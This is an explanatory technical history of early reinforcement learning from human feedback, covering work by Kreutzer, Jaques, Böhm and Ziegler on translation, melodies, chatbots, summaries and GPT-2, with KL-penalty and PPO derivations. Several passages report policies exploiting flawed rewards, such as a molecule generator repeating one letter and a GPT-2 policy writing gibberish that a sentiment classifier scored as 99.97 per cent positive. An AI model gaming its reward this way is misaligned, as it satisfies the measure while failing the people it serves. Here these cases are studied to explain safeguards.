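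Both reward models were weak but still improved translation. A translation system trained on general text scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings and to 27.8 with the one trained on choices. Training directly on the 800 rated translations, without a reward model, reached only 27.5. Direct training soon overfit the 800 examples, whereas a reward model could keep scoring new translations.

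It is unclear how much of the gain came from the human labels. Eight hundred examples were too few to train a neural network, so Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 other translations labelled with BLEU scores, and about four in five training batches came from these. The main results don't include a reward model trained only on the added translations. The researchers also evaluated the final translations only with automatic metrics, although the study was about learning from people.

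During training, the researchers made the system choose its words less randomly so that it would not write translations unlike any the reward model had been trained on. A research group working on music had already found a more direct way to prevent this.

### The origin of the KL penalty

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) wanted to improve a network that had learned from 30,000 songs to write melodies by predicting one note at a time. Its melodies wandered, and 63 per cent of its notes were in excessively repeated passages. The researchers wrote a reward based on rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. They knew the rules were incomplete, so a melody could satisfy all of them and still be unpleasant.

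Earlier systems, such as that of Ranzato and colleagues, had used the pretrained model as a starting point that reinforcement learning could then overwrite. Jaques and colleagues kept a fixed copy of it throughout training and penalised the policy for departing from it. With ρ for the fixed copy, π for the policy and r for the reward, they maximised

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)$$

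The constant c sets the balance, with a larger c keeping the policy closer to the original. Because the probability of a sequence is a product over its steps, the penalty splits into one term for each note. At a step where the policy plays note a after the sequence s, it receives

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \ln \rho(a \mid s) - \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

Suppose the policy plays a note with probability 0.9. If the original model gave that note a probability of 0.5, the last two terms add up to −0.59. If the original model gave it 0.01, they add up to −4.5, so the reward must be much larger to justify the note. The term with ρ favours notes that are plausible in real songs. The term with π discourages the policy from putting too much probability on any one note, which keeps the melodies varied.

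Control theorists had studied KL penalties for years, usually measuring how far a policy moved from its previous version or from a uniform distribution. The new step was to measure how far it moved from a fixed copy of a model trained on data. The reward could then correct particular faults while the copy supplied what the reward's rules left out.

After training, excessive repetition almost disappeared, and the share of notes in motifs rose from 6 per cent to about 75 per cent in the two best versions. A version trained on the rules without the penalty also learned to follow them, but the original model assigned its notes about the same probability as random picks from the 38 available options. Jaques and colleagues then played pairs of melodies to listeners on Mechanical Turk and collected 192 ratings. The listeners rated melodies from all three versions with the penalty significantly higher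 than those from the original network. They did not hear the version without the penalty, so the ratings support combining the rules with the penalty but do not isolate the penalty's contribution.

Even with the penalty, a network could exploit a flawed reward. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a network to write the character strings that chemists use to encode molecules, with a reward for drug-like properties. The network learned to score well by repeating the letter N or writing long chains of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add rules against both.

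### Users' reactions as a reward

Three years later Natasha Jaques, first author of *Sequence Tutor*, applied the penalty to conversation. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) also replaced the hand-written rules with signs of users' enjoyment. Users seldom rate a chatbot's replies, but their own messages may show whether they are pleased. The researchers put more than 40 chatbots online, collected 14,232 pairs of user message and reply, and computed the rewards afterwards from the text.

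One reward measured the sentiment of the user's messages, using a model that had learned emotional tone by predicting the emojis in tweets. Others measured how many words the user typed, how long the conversation lasted and how often "ha" appeared, as a sign of laughter. Another measured how close the bot's reply was in meaning to the user's message. The bot also earned a reward for asking questions, regardless of what the user did. The total reward gave these signals roughly equal weight. Nobody had labelled replies as good or bad, so the total depended on the researchers' assumption that these signals reflect enjoyment.

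The researchers wanted to test each bot before releasing it to the public, so the bots learned only from stored conversations. They used Q-learning, in which a network predicts the total future reward that would follow each possible next word. The vocabulary has 20,000 words, so the stored conversations contain almost none of the possible choices, and the predictions for the rest are guesses. A system that picks the highest prediction tends to pick overestimates. Talking to people would reveal these errors, but a fixed set of conversations can't. The KL penalty lowers the score of implausible words, which steers the policy back towards choices that the data cover.

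Without the penalty, the bot learned to ask a question in every reply and to use all 30 tokens allowed, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, the replies stayed mostly readable and became more cheerful and polite. Ninety people recruited on Mechanical Turk talked with the bots and gave 718 ratings on seven-point scales. The basic bot without the penalty averaged 1.87 for quality, and the three versions with it averaged between 2.33 and 2.60. Total scores on five measures, including fluency and empathy, were 11.9 without the penalty and 14.0 to 14.7 with it, out of a possible 35. Jaques and colleagues report that the difference in totals was statistically significant.

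A footnote gives a less favourable comparison, with the pretrained model that the bots started from. The trained bots drew more of the intended reactions from users, but users did not rate their quality any higher. The authors attribute this to the rewards, which covered only part of what makes a conversation good. The penalty had still prevented reinforcement learning from ruining the conversation.

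Jaques and colleagues also trained bots on one signal at a time. The bot trained on sentiment had the best quality rating, 2.47 (±0.32), while a bot trained on users' explicit up and down votes had 2.14 (±0.38). They took this as evidence that implicit signals are a more practical source of feedback, because people vote too rarely. However, the margins of error overlap, so the ratings alone do not show which signal is better. The bot trained to make users write more did not reliably do so with new users, and the bot trained on laughter became supportive and cheerful but scored only 1.96 for quality.

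### A reward fitted to ratings of summaries

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues returned to direct judgements of summary quality. They used an existing collection of ratings for 500 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each article had five summaries, one by a human author and four by automatic systems, two of which were from Paulus and colleagues. Five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of each of the 2,500 summaries from −1 to 1.

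Böhm and colleagues first checked how well ROUGE matched these ratings. They needed a metric that could judge individual summaries, not just rank whole systems, because reinforcement learning rewards or discourages one summary at a time. The rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and the human ratings of individual summaries was only 0.29. The researchers called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked among the top two of its five. Of the summaries that ROUGE-1 scored as good, 39 per cent met this definition. Leaving ties aside, at most two summaries in five could qualify, so random picks might have been right up to 40 per cent of the time. BLEU and METEOR did little better. None of these summarisers had been trained on the new reward, so the weakness was present before any training could exploit it.

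They then trained reward models that read the article and the summary but no reference, and compared two loss functions. The regression loss is the squared difference between the human rating R* of a summary y for an article x and the model's prediction R:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regression}} = \big(R^*(x,y) - R(x,y)\big)^2$$

The preference loss applies the Bradley–Terry formula to two summaries of the same article, with y⁺ for the one that people rated higher and y⁻ for the other:

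$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} = -\ln \frac{e^{R(x,y^+)}}{e^{R(x,y^+)} + e^{R(x,y^-)}}$$

Suppose people rated two summaries 0.8 and 0.4. A model that predicts 0.5 and 0.6 has small regression losses, 0.09 and 0.04, but puts the summaries in the wrong order. A model that predicts 3 and 1 has larger regression losses, 4.84 and 0.36, but is more useful for choosing between summaries because it puts them in the right order. Its preference loss is 0.13, compared with 0.74 for the first model.

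The best reward model had a rank correlation of 0.505 with human ratings when trained with the preference loss and 0.487 with the regression loss. Of the summaries it picked as good, 56 and 54 per cent, respectively, were good. Both losses used the same ratings, so the experiment compares only ways of training on them. The small difference therefore does not contradict the finding of Kreutzer and colleagues, who compared ways of asking people for their judgements.

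The choice of text encoder mattered more than the loss. The best model encoded the article and summary with BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text, and a small network turned the encoding into a score. The same kind of network reached only 0.32 and 0.35 with two encoders without such pretraining. Pretraining had evidently made up for the small number of ratings.

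### Readers preferred the learned reward

Böhm and colleagues used the learned reward to train two summarisers. The first copied sentences from the article. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles from 1 to 3, and it averaged 2.52, against 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems trained on ROUGE. The lowest-rated system had the highest ROUGE scores of the three. Its summaries were longer, and four of the 30 contained redundant sentences. The three systems differed in more than their rewards, though, and the new one also received a small hand-written bonus for choosing any of the article's first three sentences.

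A second experiment came closer to isolating the reward. The researchers took the system of Chen and Bansal, in which one part selects sentences and another rewrites them, and trained the selecting part on either ROUGE or the learned reward. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles:

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average human rating | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 | 15% of articles |
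| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 2.20 | 75% of articles |

Training on the learned reward lowered ROUGE scores but raised human ratings, and the difference in ratings was statistically significant. The comparison covered only twenty articles. Six summaries from the system trained on ROUGE were repetitive, compared with two from the system trained on the learned reward, but the researchers had also capped the length of the latter's summaries, which may have helped reduce repetition. Even so, this was direct evidence that readers could prefer summaries from a system trained on a reward fitted to people's judgements over those from a system trained on a hand-written score.

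The reward did not train the part of the system that wrote the sentences, and that part still made factual errors. For example, one article said that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent Floyd Mayweather was late for a workout, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. Dividing the work this way also made the learned reward harder to exploit, because a policy that can only select sentences from a news article has far less opportunity to discover strange text that the reward model overrates than a policy that writes every word itself.

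### What the experiments on text lacked

None of these groups used a reward learned from human judgement to train a large pretrained language model to write. Böhm and colleagues used BERT only in the reward model, and they kept BERT's parameters fixed because they had so few ratings. Jaques and colleagues knew of newer models such as GPT-2, but chose an older recurrent design for their chatbots because they hoped to train separately on single replies and whole conversations later. The systems that wrote the text had learned mainly from material for their own task, such as translated sentence pairs or film dialogue, and had much less general knowledge of language than a large pretrained model.

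Each group also worked on a single language task with its own architecture, labels and training algorithm. Ratings worked better than choices in translation, but the preference loss did slightly better in summarisation, and nobody could tell whether the task or the method caused the difference. Running one method on several tasks would have made it easier to separate the two effects.

The labels came from other systems' outputs. Kreutzer and colleagues collected ratings once, before training began. Jaques and colleagues trained their chatbots on conversations with more than 40 other models, and Böhm and colleagues used ratings of summaries that their systems had not written. If training led to a new kind of error, no one would label it, so the reward model could not learn that it was an error. Christiano and colleagues had already seen this happen in Pong. Ziegler and colleagues took up all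 three matters in 2019, when they applied human comparisons and a KL penalty to GPT-2.

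## How Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on human choices, 2019

In September 2019 Ziegler and colleagues, a team at OpenAI that included Christiano, trained GPT-2, then OpenAI's largest family of pretrained language models, on people's choices between its outputs. The team fitted a reward model to the choices and used it to train GPT-2, with a KL penalty like the one Jaques and colleagues had used for melodies and chatbots. They applied this method to four tasks: continuing book passages in a happy tone, continuing them with vivid physical description, summarising news articles, and summarising Reddit posts.

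### The case for human data in reinforcement learning

The team had in mind tasks that lack enough good examples and for which a programmatic reward is a poor proxy for what people want. They gave one reason for the work based on capability and another based on safety.

Ziegler and colleagues' capability argument is that reinforcement learning for language needs human data, just as supervised learning does. Imitation cannot correct mistakes that a model makes only when continuing its own text. Reinforcement learning can, but Paulus and colleagues had shown that using ROUGE as the reward may make summaries worse. Conversation has both problems, because its goal is hard to define without involving the person having it, and a long exchange gives a model trained by imitation many chances to drift from its training examples.

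The safety argument is that people express complicated wishes in language, so methods for teaching machines what people want have to work on language. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), adds that a learned reward allows training to include a criterion such as "don't lie". The team also hoped to prepare for proposals such as debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Those proposals are meant for questions that people cannot judge unaided, and they require models that can explain themselves in words. The team did not expect the language models of 2019 to be ready for the full versions of these proposals.

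Other users had more everyday motives. *gpt 2 preference learning*, a page on Gwern.net, describes using the method for poetry. The alternative is to train a network to imitate a vast mixture of good and terrible poems and hope it learns what makes a poem good.

### Four candidates for each prompt

The team used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, pretrained on a large collection of web pages. For the two style tasks, they first fine-tuned it on books so that its continuations already read like passages from one. The model then received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more. For summaries, it received up to 500 tokens of an article or post, followed by "TL;DR:", which web users write before a summary. It then wrote up to 75 tokens.

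They also made the model's choice of words less random by lowering a setting called the temperature, T. This raises every next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, which the team used for news articles, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. They used 0.7 for the other three tasks. The team built this change into the reference model ρ, so the policy π and the reference model were identical when training began. In an informal test for Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of the team's released code, leaving the change out made the KL divergence rise faster than expected and worsened the results.

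For each prompt, the model wrote four candidates, and a labeller hired through Scale AI picked the best. Labellers received short instructions, which for the first task were to choose the most positive and happy continuation. The researchers also labelled a set of comparisons themselves to give the labellers further guidance.

Text that stops mid-sentence is awkward to judge, so labellers saw only continuations with a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens, cut off at that point. During training, a simple programmed rule overrode the reward model and gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without such a full stop. Summaries received the same reward if they had no line break between the 55th and 75th tokens.

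### From a choice to a loss

The team built the reward model from a second copy of ρ, replacing the layer that produces next-token probabilities with a new layer that produces a single number. The reward model takes the prompt and response as one continuous text, and its output at the last token is the reward. The new layer starts with random weights, so its first scores are meaningless, but the layers beneath it retain what GPT-2 learned about language.

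Christiano and colleagues had used the Bradley–Terry formula, which covers choices between two options. To extend it to four, give each candidate a strength of $e^{r}$, where r is its score. Lambert writes the two-way formula in the same terms: the odds that a person prefers candidate i to candidate j are $e^{r_i}$ to $e^{r_j}$. Now assume that these odds stay the same when other candidates are also on offer. The four probabilities must then be proportional to the four strengths, and because they add up to 1, each is its own strength divided by the total. If the labeller chose candidate b, the probability of that choice was

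$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

As with two options, training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. Averaged over the set S of labelled examples, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y_i\},b)\sim S}\left[\ln \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

Ziegler and colleagues print this equation without the minus sign. Minimising the printed version would train the reward model to give the lowest scores to the samples the labellers chose.

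If four candidates have scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, their strengths are 2.718, 1.649, 1 and 0.607, which add up to 5.974. If the labeller picks the first, the probability of that choice is 2.718/5.974, or 0.455, and the loss is −ln 0.455, or 0.787. If the labeller picks the last, the probability is 0.102 and the loss is 2.29. A reward model that scores all four the same has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, whichever the labeller picks.

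The derivative of the loss with respect to a candidate's score gives the size of the correction to that score. It is P(b) − 1 for the chosen candidate and the candidate's own probability for each of the others. When the labeller picks the first of the four, the upward correction to its score is 0.545, and the downward corrections to the other three are 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. The most probable of those three gets the largest downward correction, and the four corrections sum to zero.

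The assumption about odds is convenient, but it can fail when candidates are similar. If two of three equally good summaries are almost word for word the same, people might well pick the distinct one half the time and each of the similar ones a quarter of the time, whereas equal scores predict a third each. Similar candidates were common in this work because all the samples in a labelling request usually came from the same model.

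As in the two-way case, the choices do not fix the zero point of the scale, so the team rescaled the reward model so that its scores for text generated by ρ had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the raw scores had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the code would multiply each by 0.5 and subtract 1.5. A consistent scale matters because training weighs the reward against the KL penalty, and doubling every score would halve the penalty's relative weight.

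### A penalty for text the reference model finds unlikely

Training the policy did not maximise r alone. For each response y to a prompt x, the policy received

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm (the log-ratio) is the KL divergence.

The deduction can reverse the order of two responses. With β at 0.1, a response with a score of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 8 ends up with 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2, while a response with a score of 1.5 and a log-ratio of 1 ends up with 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. The first response loses more because the policy has made it about 3,000 times as probable as it was under the reference model (e⁸ ≈ 2,981). The order reverses only if β is above about 0.07. The team set β at 0.1 for news articles, where the second response would rank higher, and at 0.03 for Reddit posts, where the first would.

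The code applies the penalty at every token but adds the reward model's score only at the last one. Hugging Face gives an example of a three-token response whose log-ratios after one update are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. The policy is now less likely than the reference model to write the first two tokens, so each gets a small bonus. It is more likely to write the third, which gets a deduction. With β at 0.15 and a final score of 0.4, the three rewards are 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305. Their sum is 0.36, the same as the formula gives for the whole response.

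Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty for three purposes. It preserves variety, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the two style tasks, it also encourages coherence and relevance, which were part of the goal but which labellers did not judge.

To see what would happen without the penalty, the researchers used an artificial reward. They trained a small classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and used its confidence that a text was positive as the score. A policy trained on this score without the penalty produced the same string after three unrelated passages: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave the text a 99.97 per cent probability of being positive.

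They then tried a bonus for variety without comparing the output with the reference model. The output varied a little more, but it was still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly" and repeated names. The classifier's average score was about the same. The bonus replaced only the π term in the penalty. Nothing replaced the ρ term, which rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability.

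### Two million episodes of PPO

The team updated the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017. In REINFORCE, each batch of samples normally supports one update, because the samples have to come from the current policy. PPO reuses a batch for several updates and discourages the policy from moving far in the process. For each token, let w be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let A be its advantage, the amount by which the reward that followed exceeded a prediction. An extra output layer on the policy network makes this prediction, which serves as the baseline. PPO maximises the average of

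$$\min\big(wA,\; \mathrm{clip}(w,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big)$$

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of the range. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well, the policy gains by raising the probability to 0.12 but gains nothing from going further. If the token turned out badly, the incentive to lower its probability stops at 0.08.

This limits only how fast the policy changes, because the limit is reset with every batch. Ten batches in a row could raise a token's probability sixfold. The policy generated 2 million responses, or episodes, in total. With batches of 1,024 for the style tasks and 512 for summarisation, that makes about 1,950 and 3,900 batches, and the algorithm went through each batch four times. PPO therefore cannot keep the policy near its starting point over a whole run. The KL penalty serves that purpose, since it is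 always measured from the same fixed model.

Clipping also removes the incentive to move further but does not prevent the movement. When Hugging Face reproduced the code, the largest ratio near the start of training was 1.23 with the original software library's version of the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the parameters. With another library's version, which treats one tiny constant differently, the largest ratio was 1.81 and clipping occurred 4.4 times as often. After Hugging Face copied the original version's behaviour, the reproduction closely matched the original learning curves on the style tasks.

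### Adjusting the penalty during training

A fixed β did not guarantee a fixed distance from the reference model. Runs that differed only in their random starting conditions sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences. That made them hard to compare, since a policy that has moved further has usually earned more reward by giving up more of its natural style. For some experiments, the team therefore chose the divergence they wanted and let β vary. After each batch t they computed the relative error, limited it to 20 per cent either way, and changed β by a tenth of the result:

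$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \rho) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

The target divergence for positive sentiment was 10. If the divergence is 15, the error is 0.5, the limit reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2 per cent. If the divergence is 9, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1 per cent. The limit keeps one unusual batch from disrupting training, but β can still double in 35 batches if the divergence stays too far above the target.

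The target divergence for vivid description was 6. Divergence is measured over the whole response on a logarithmic scale. At a divergence of 10, a typical response is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. For a 24-token response, that is a factor of about 1.5 per token. For summaries, the team kept β fixed.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a given reward and a given β, a short calculation shows which policy training is heading towards. Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The quantity to maximise is

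$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

Define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total Z, so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \ln Z + \beta \ln\big(\pi^*(y)/\rho(y)\big)$. When this replaces r(y) in the first equation, the terms with ρ cancel and leave

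$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out this derivation line by line. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula another way and points out that it holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or a correctness check. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) notes that several later training methods, including Direct Preference Optimization, start from the same objective.

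The warm and curt replies from the first section provide a test of the formula. The reference model gives each reply a probability of 0.5, the rewards are 1 for the warm reply and 0 for the curt one, and β is 1. The formula then gives the warm reply a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.73. That policy has a penalised score of ln((e + 1)/2), or 0.62, which is higher than the 0.53 for a policy that chooses the warm reply nine times in ten.

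For any two responses a and b, the formula can also be written as odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives a warm reply only once in a hundred times. With β at 1, a reward lead of 1 multiplies the warm reply's odds of 1 to 99 by 2.7, which raises its probability from 1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. With β at 0.1, the same lead multiplies the odds by 22,026 and raises the probability to 99.6 per cent.

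Training of this kind therefore reweights text that the model could already produce. If the reference model gives a response a probability of zero, no reward can raise it. A language model gives some probability to every string of tokens, so very improbable responses are hard to raise rather than impossible. If one response is e⁵⁰ times less probable than another under the reference model, its reward must be 50β higher for the two to become equally probable. With β at 0.1, that is a difference of 5, or five standard deviations of the rewards for the reference model's own responses. A reward model could still produce a difference that large if it badly overrates some strange text.

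The formula gives the optimal policy π*, but a trained policy may not reach it. To measure the gap, Ziegler and colleagues used the artificial sentiment reward and estimated what π* would earn by sampling many continuations from ρ and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. This method becomes impractical at high divergences, where almost all of the weight falls on continuations so rare that a sample of feasible size is unlikely to include them.

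Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and π* is the updated belief. They argue that this explains the penalty better than reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning normally aims to find the best action, so a policy trained on reward alone should end up giving the same top-scoring response every time. In their view, that would be a fault even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model ought to produce a range of text. They concede that one might want only the best output for translation or summarisation, though a model that keeps its full range of probabilities can also indicate how uncertain it is.

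As evidence, Korbak and colleagues note that reinforcement learning without the penalty degrades the text, while a related method that pulls a model towards a target distribution, and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. They conclude that staying close to a target distribution accounts for the success. The dispute does not affect the 2019 algorithm, because both descriptions lead to the same π*. The Bayesian description helps with diagnosis because it separates a badly chosen target from a failure to reach a good one. It does not make the reward more accurate, and the gibberish that the variety bonus failed to fix came from inaccurate rewards for strange text.

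### Labelling before training or during it

The simplest way to collect the choices is offline. Labellers judge only text written by ρ, the team trains the reward model once, and the policy then trains against it without further human input. The risk is that nobody labels the policy's new behaviour, as happened in Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment.

In online collection, labellers also judge text from the current policy throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues set the pace with a schedule. If $N_r^0$ is the number of labels at the start, $N_r$ the number at the end and $N_\pi$ the total of 2 million episodes, then before episode n the system must have

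$$l(n) = N_r^0 + (N_r - N_r^0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

labels. A run that begins with 10,000 labels and ends with 60,000 would need 31,875 of them a quarter of the way through, 47,500 at the halfway point and 56,875 after three quarters. Most of the new labels therefore arrive early, when they can still influence much of the training. If the labellers fell behind, training paused. The system kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for them so that they always had work. Offline collection is the special case in which all the labels exist at the start.

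Some requests mixed two responses from ρ, the policy's starting point, with two from the current policy to measure how often labellers preferred the current policy's responses. The team also added these choices to the reward model's training data. They were probably valuable because an ordinary request compares responses from only one stage of training, so it cannot show whether later responses are better than earlier ones.

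Online collection was hard to run because labelling, reward training and policy training all had to work at once. An error in any of them stopped the whole system, and the researchers often had to switch back to offline runs to find it. According to OpenAI, labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them. Scale AI monitored its freelancers by mixing in test questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed, but by the time it identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The test questions also used text from ρ, so they looked less like the real requests as the policy changed, and an attentive worker could have told them apart.

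The team planned to collect labels in batches in future work. They would label a large set of responses, train the reward model, train the policy with the reward model frozen, and then label a large set of responses from the new policy. With this schedule, labels could take days to arrive, and the researchers could examine each part of the system separately.

### Two separate networks

In the online runs, the team trained the reward model once before the first episode and 19 more times during training. Each time they started from a fresh copy of ρ with a new random output layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. Starting over was practical because human labels are expensive and therefore few. It also limited overfitting, because if they had kept training the same reward model, it would have gone through the earliest labels 20 times and might have memorised them.

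Ziegler and colleagues had hoped to use a single network as both policy and reward model, with one output layer for the next token and another for the reward. Sharing would have saved computation. It might also have let the reward model benefit from what the policy was learning and stay capable enough that the policy could not exploit it. They tried several times and failed, which they attributed to the imbalance in the data. There were at most 60,000 labels for 2 million episodes, or more than 30 episodes per label. To keep predicting rewards well despite so many policy updates, the network needed many passes over the same labels, and it overfitted them, so they kept the policy and reward model separate.

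### Why choices replaced ratings

An early version of the project asked labellers to rate each response from 1 to 10. Ratings can convey more than choices because they show how good each response is as well as which is better. However, conscientious labellers often used the scale differently, so the team had to convert their scores to a common standard, and it was hard to tell an unusual labeller from a bad one. Ratings also clustered around a few values, which made careless work harder to detect. If most good answers to the test questions are 7 or 8, a worker who always enters 7 without reading will look reliable, whereas one who always picks the first of four candidates will be right only about a quarter of the time.

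The last problem was that labellers raised their standards as the policy improved, so their scores drifted. A continuation that got an 8 at the start might get only a 6 later, and a reward model trained on both scores would receive contradictory information about equally good text. Choosing among four responses from the same stage of training avoids this problem, because the labeller judges all four by the same standard. Experiments on artificial tasks also showed that comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores.

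Kreutzer and colleagues had found ratings easier to learn from than choices. But they collected the ratings only once, for a fixed set of translations, so a changing policy could not cause the raters' standards to drift.

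## What the 2019 GPT-2 experiments found

Ziegler and colleagues called their results mixed. About 5,000 human choices were enough to change the style of GPT-2's writing, and labellers clearly preferred the new style. Labellers preferred summaries from a model trained on 60,000 choices to almost every alternative, including human-written summaries. But that model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers thought the human-written summaries were better.

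### A classifier in place of people

The team first tested the method on a reward that a computer could calculate, the score of the classifier trained on Amazon reviews. This time they kept the KL penalty. The score was the logarithm of the odds that a text was positive, so 0 means an even chance and 2 means an 88 per cent chance. A simulated labeller always picked the continuation with the highest score, and the reward model learned only from those picks. The policy was a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

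With 20,000 to 60,000 picks from a perfectly consistent labeller, the policy scored nearly as high as one that received the classifier's score directly. Early in training, the policy sometimes improved faster with the learned reward than with the true one, as Christiano and colleagues had also observed. Learning from people's choices may work less well, because people are not perfectly consistent.

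The policy's reward was still well below the researchers' estimate of the best possible at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. The main experiments also stopped at 2 million episodes, so they too may have reached higher rewards with more training. Policies that could move further from the reference model kept getting higher rewards, but their text became less natural.

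### Changing style with 5,000 choices

The team used the larger GPT-2 for the tests with people. For each of 1,024 book excerpts, they showed labellers four continuations, two from each of the models being compared. Three labellers judged each excerpt, and the majority decided which model won. The table gives the share of excerpts won by the model trained on 5,000 offline choices.

| Compared with | Positive sentiment | Vivid description |
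|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 88% | 86% |
| GPT-2 trained on the review classifier | 77% | – |
| GPT-2 trained on 20,000 offline choices | 48% | 47% |
| GPT-2 trained on 5,000 online choices | 50% | 48% |

In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. Untuned GPT-2 continued with one of the visitors introducing herself and a friend. After training on human choices, the model wrote that the constable smiled in all three continuations printed in the paper. Across three such excerpts, seven of the trained model's nine printed continuations mention a smile, compared with none of the untuned model's nine. The sample is small, but it suggests that training made the model rely on smiles to sound happy.

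The model trained on the classifier sometimes wrote text that sounded like a customer review. One of its continuations includes "I love this whole room", and another recommends reading a story again. The classifier had learned from product reviews what positive text looks like. This is probably why labellers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77 per cent of cases.

The descriptive model also changed as intended. In another excerpt, a traveller called Ailia looks behind her to check that nobody is following. Untuned GPT-2 wrote, "There were no signs of anyone." The trained model wrote, "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight." The trained model's sentence is more vivid, but Kaya does not appear in the excerpt. The labellers were not judging relevance.

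Performance was similar with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 choices and declined only below 5,000. With 2,500, the sentiment model still did well but the descriptive model did not. The researchers attributed this difference to chance variation in reinforcement learning. So few choices may have been enough because GPT-2 could already represent these qualities. Earlier work had shown that pretrained language models could learn to classify sentiment from very few examples.

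The simulated labeller's 20,000 to 60,000 picks do not contradict this. The aim in that experiment was to get close to the highest score that direct training could reach, which is harder than producing text that labellers prefer to the untuned model's.

The near-even results in the last two rows cannot rule out small differences. With 1,024 excerpts, sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way. Two training runs with the same settings can also produce different models, and the researchers gave no margins of error because they had no estimate of that variation.

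### Summaries that beat the human ones

For summarisation, the main model started from untuned GPT-2 and trained on 60,000 choices collected online. The researchers compared this feedback model with four alternatives besides untuned GPT-2:

- a supervised model, fine-tuned on the reference summaries in each collection
- a combined model, which began as the supervised model and then trained on 60,000 human choices
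- the human-written references themselves
- the first three sentences of the source, a baseline known as lead-3

Each comparison covered 1,024 articles or posts. Three labellers judged each pair of summaries using the same instructions as in training, and the majority decided the winner. The ROUGE columns give the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and the other two columns show how often the feedback model won.

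| Summaries | ROUGE, Reddit | Feedback model won, Reddit | ROUGE, news | Feedback model won, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback model | 11.2 | – | 28.7 | – |
| Untuned GPT-2 | 10.6 | 96% | 20.6 | 91% |
| Supervised model | 11.9 | 97% | 31.1 | 80% |
| Combined model | 12.5 | 80% | 31.6 | 74% |
| Human references | – | 96% | – | 84% |
| First three sentences | 11.8 | 45% | 31.6 | 40% |

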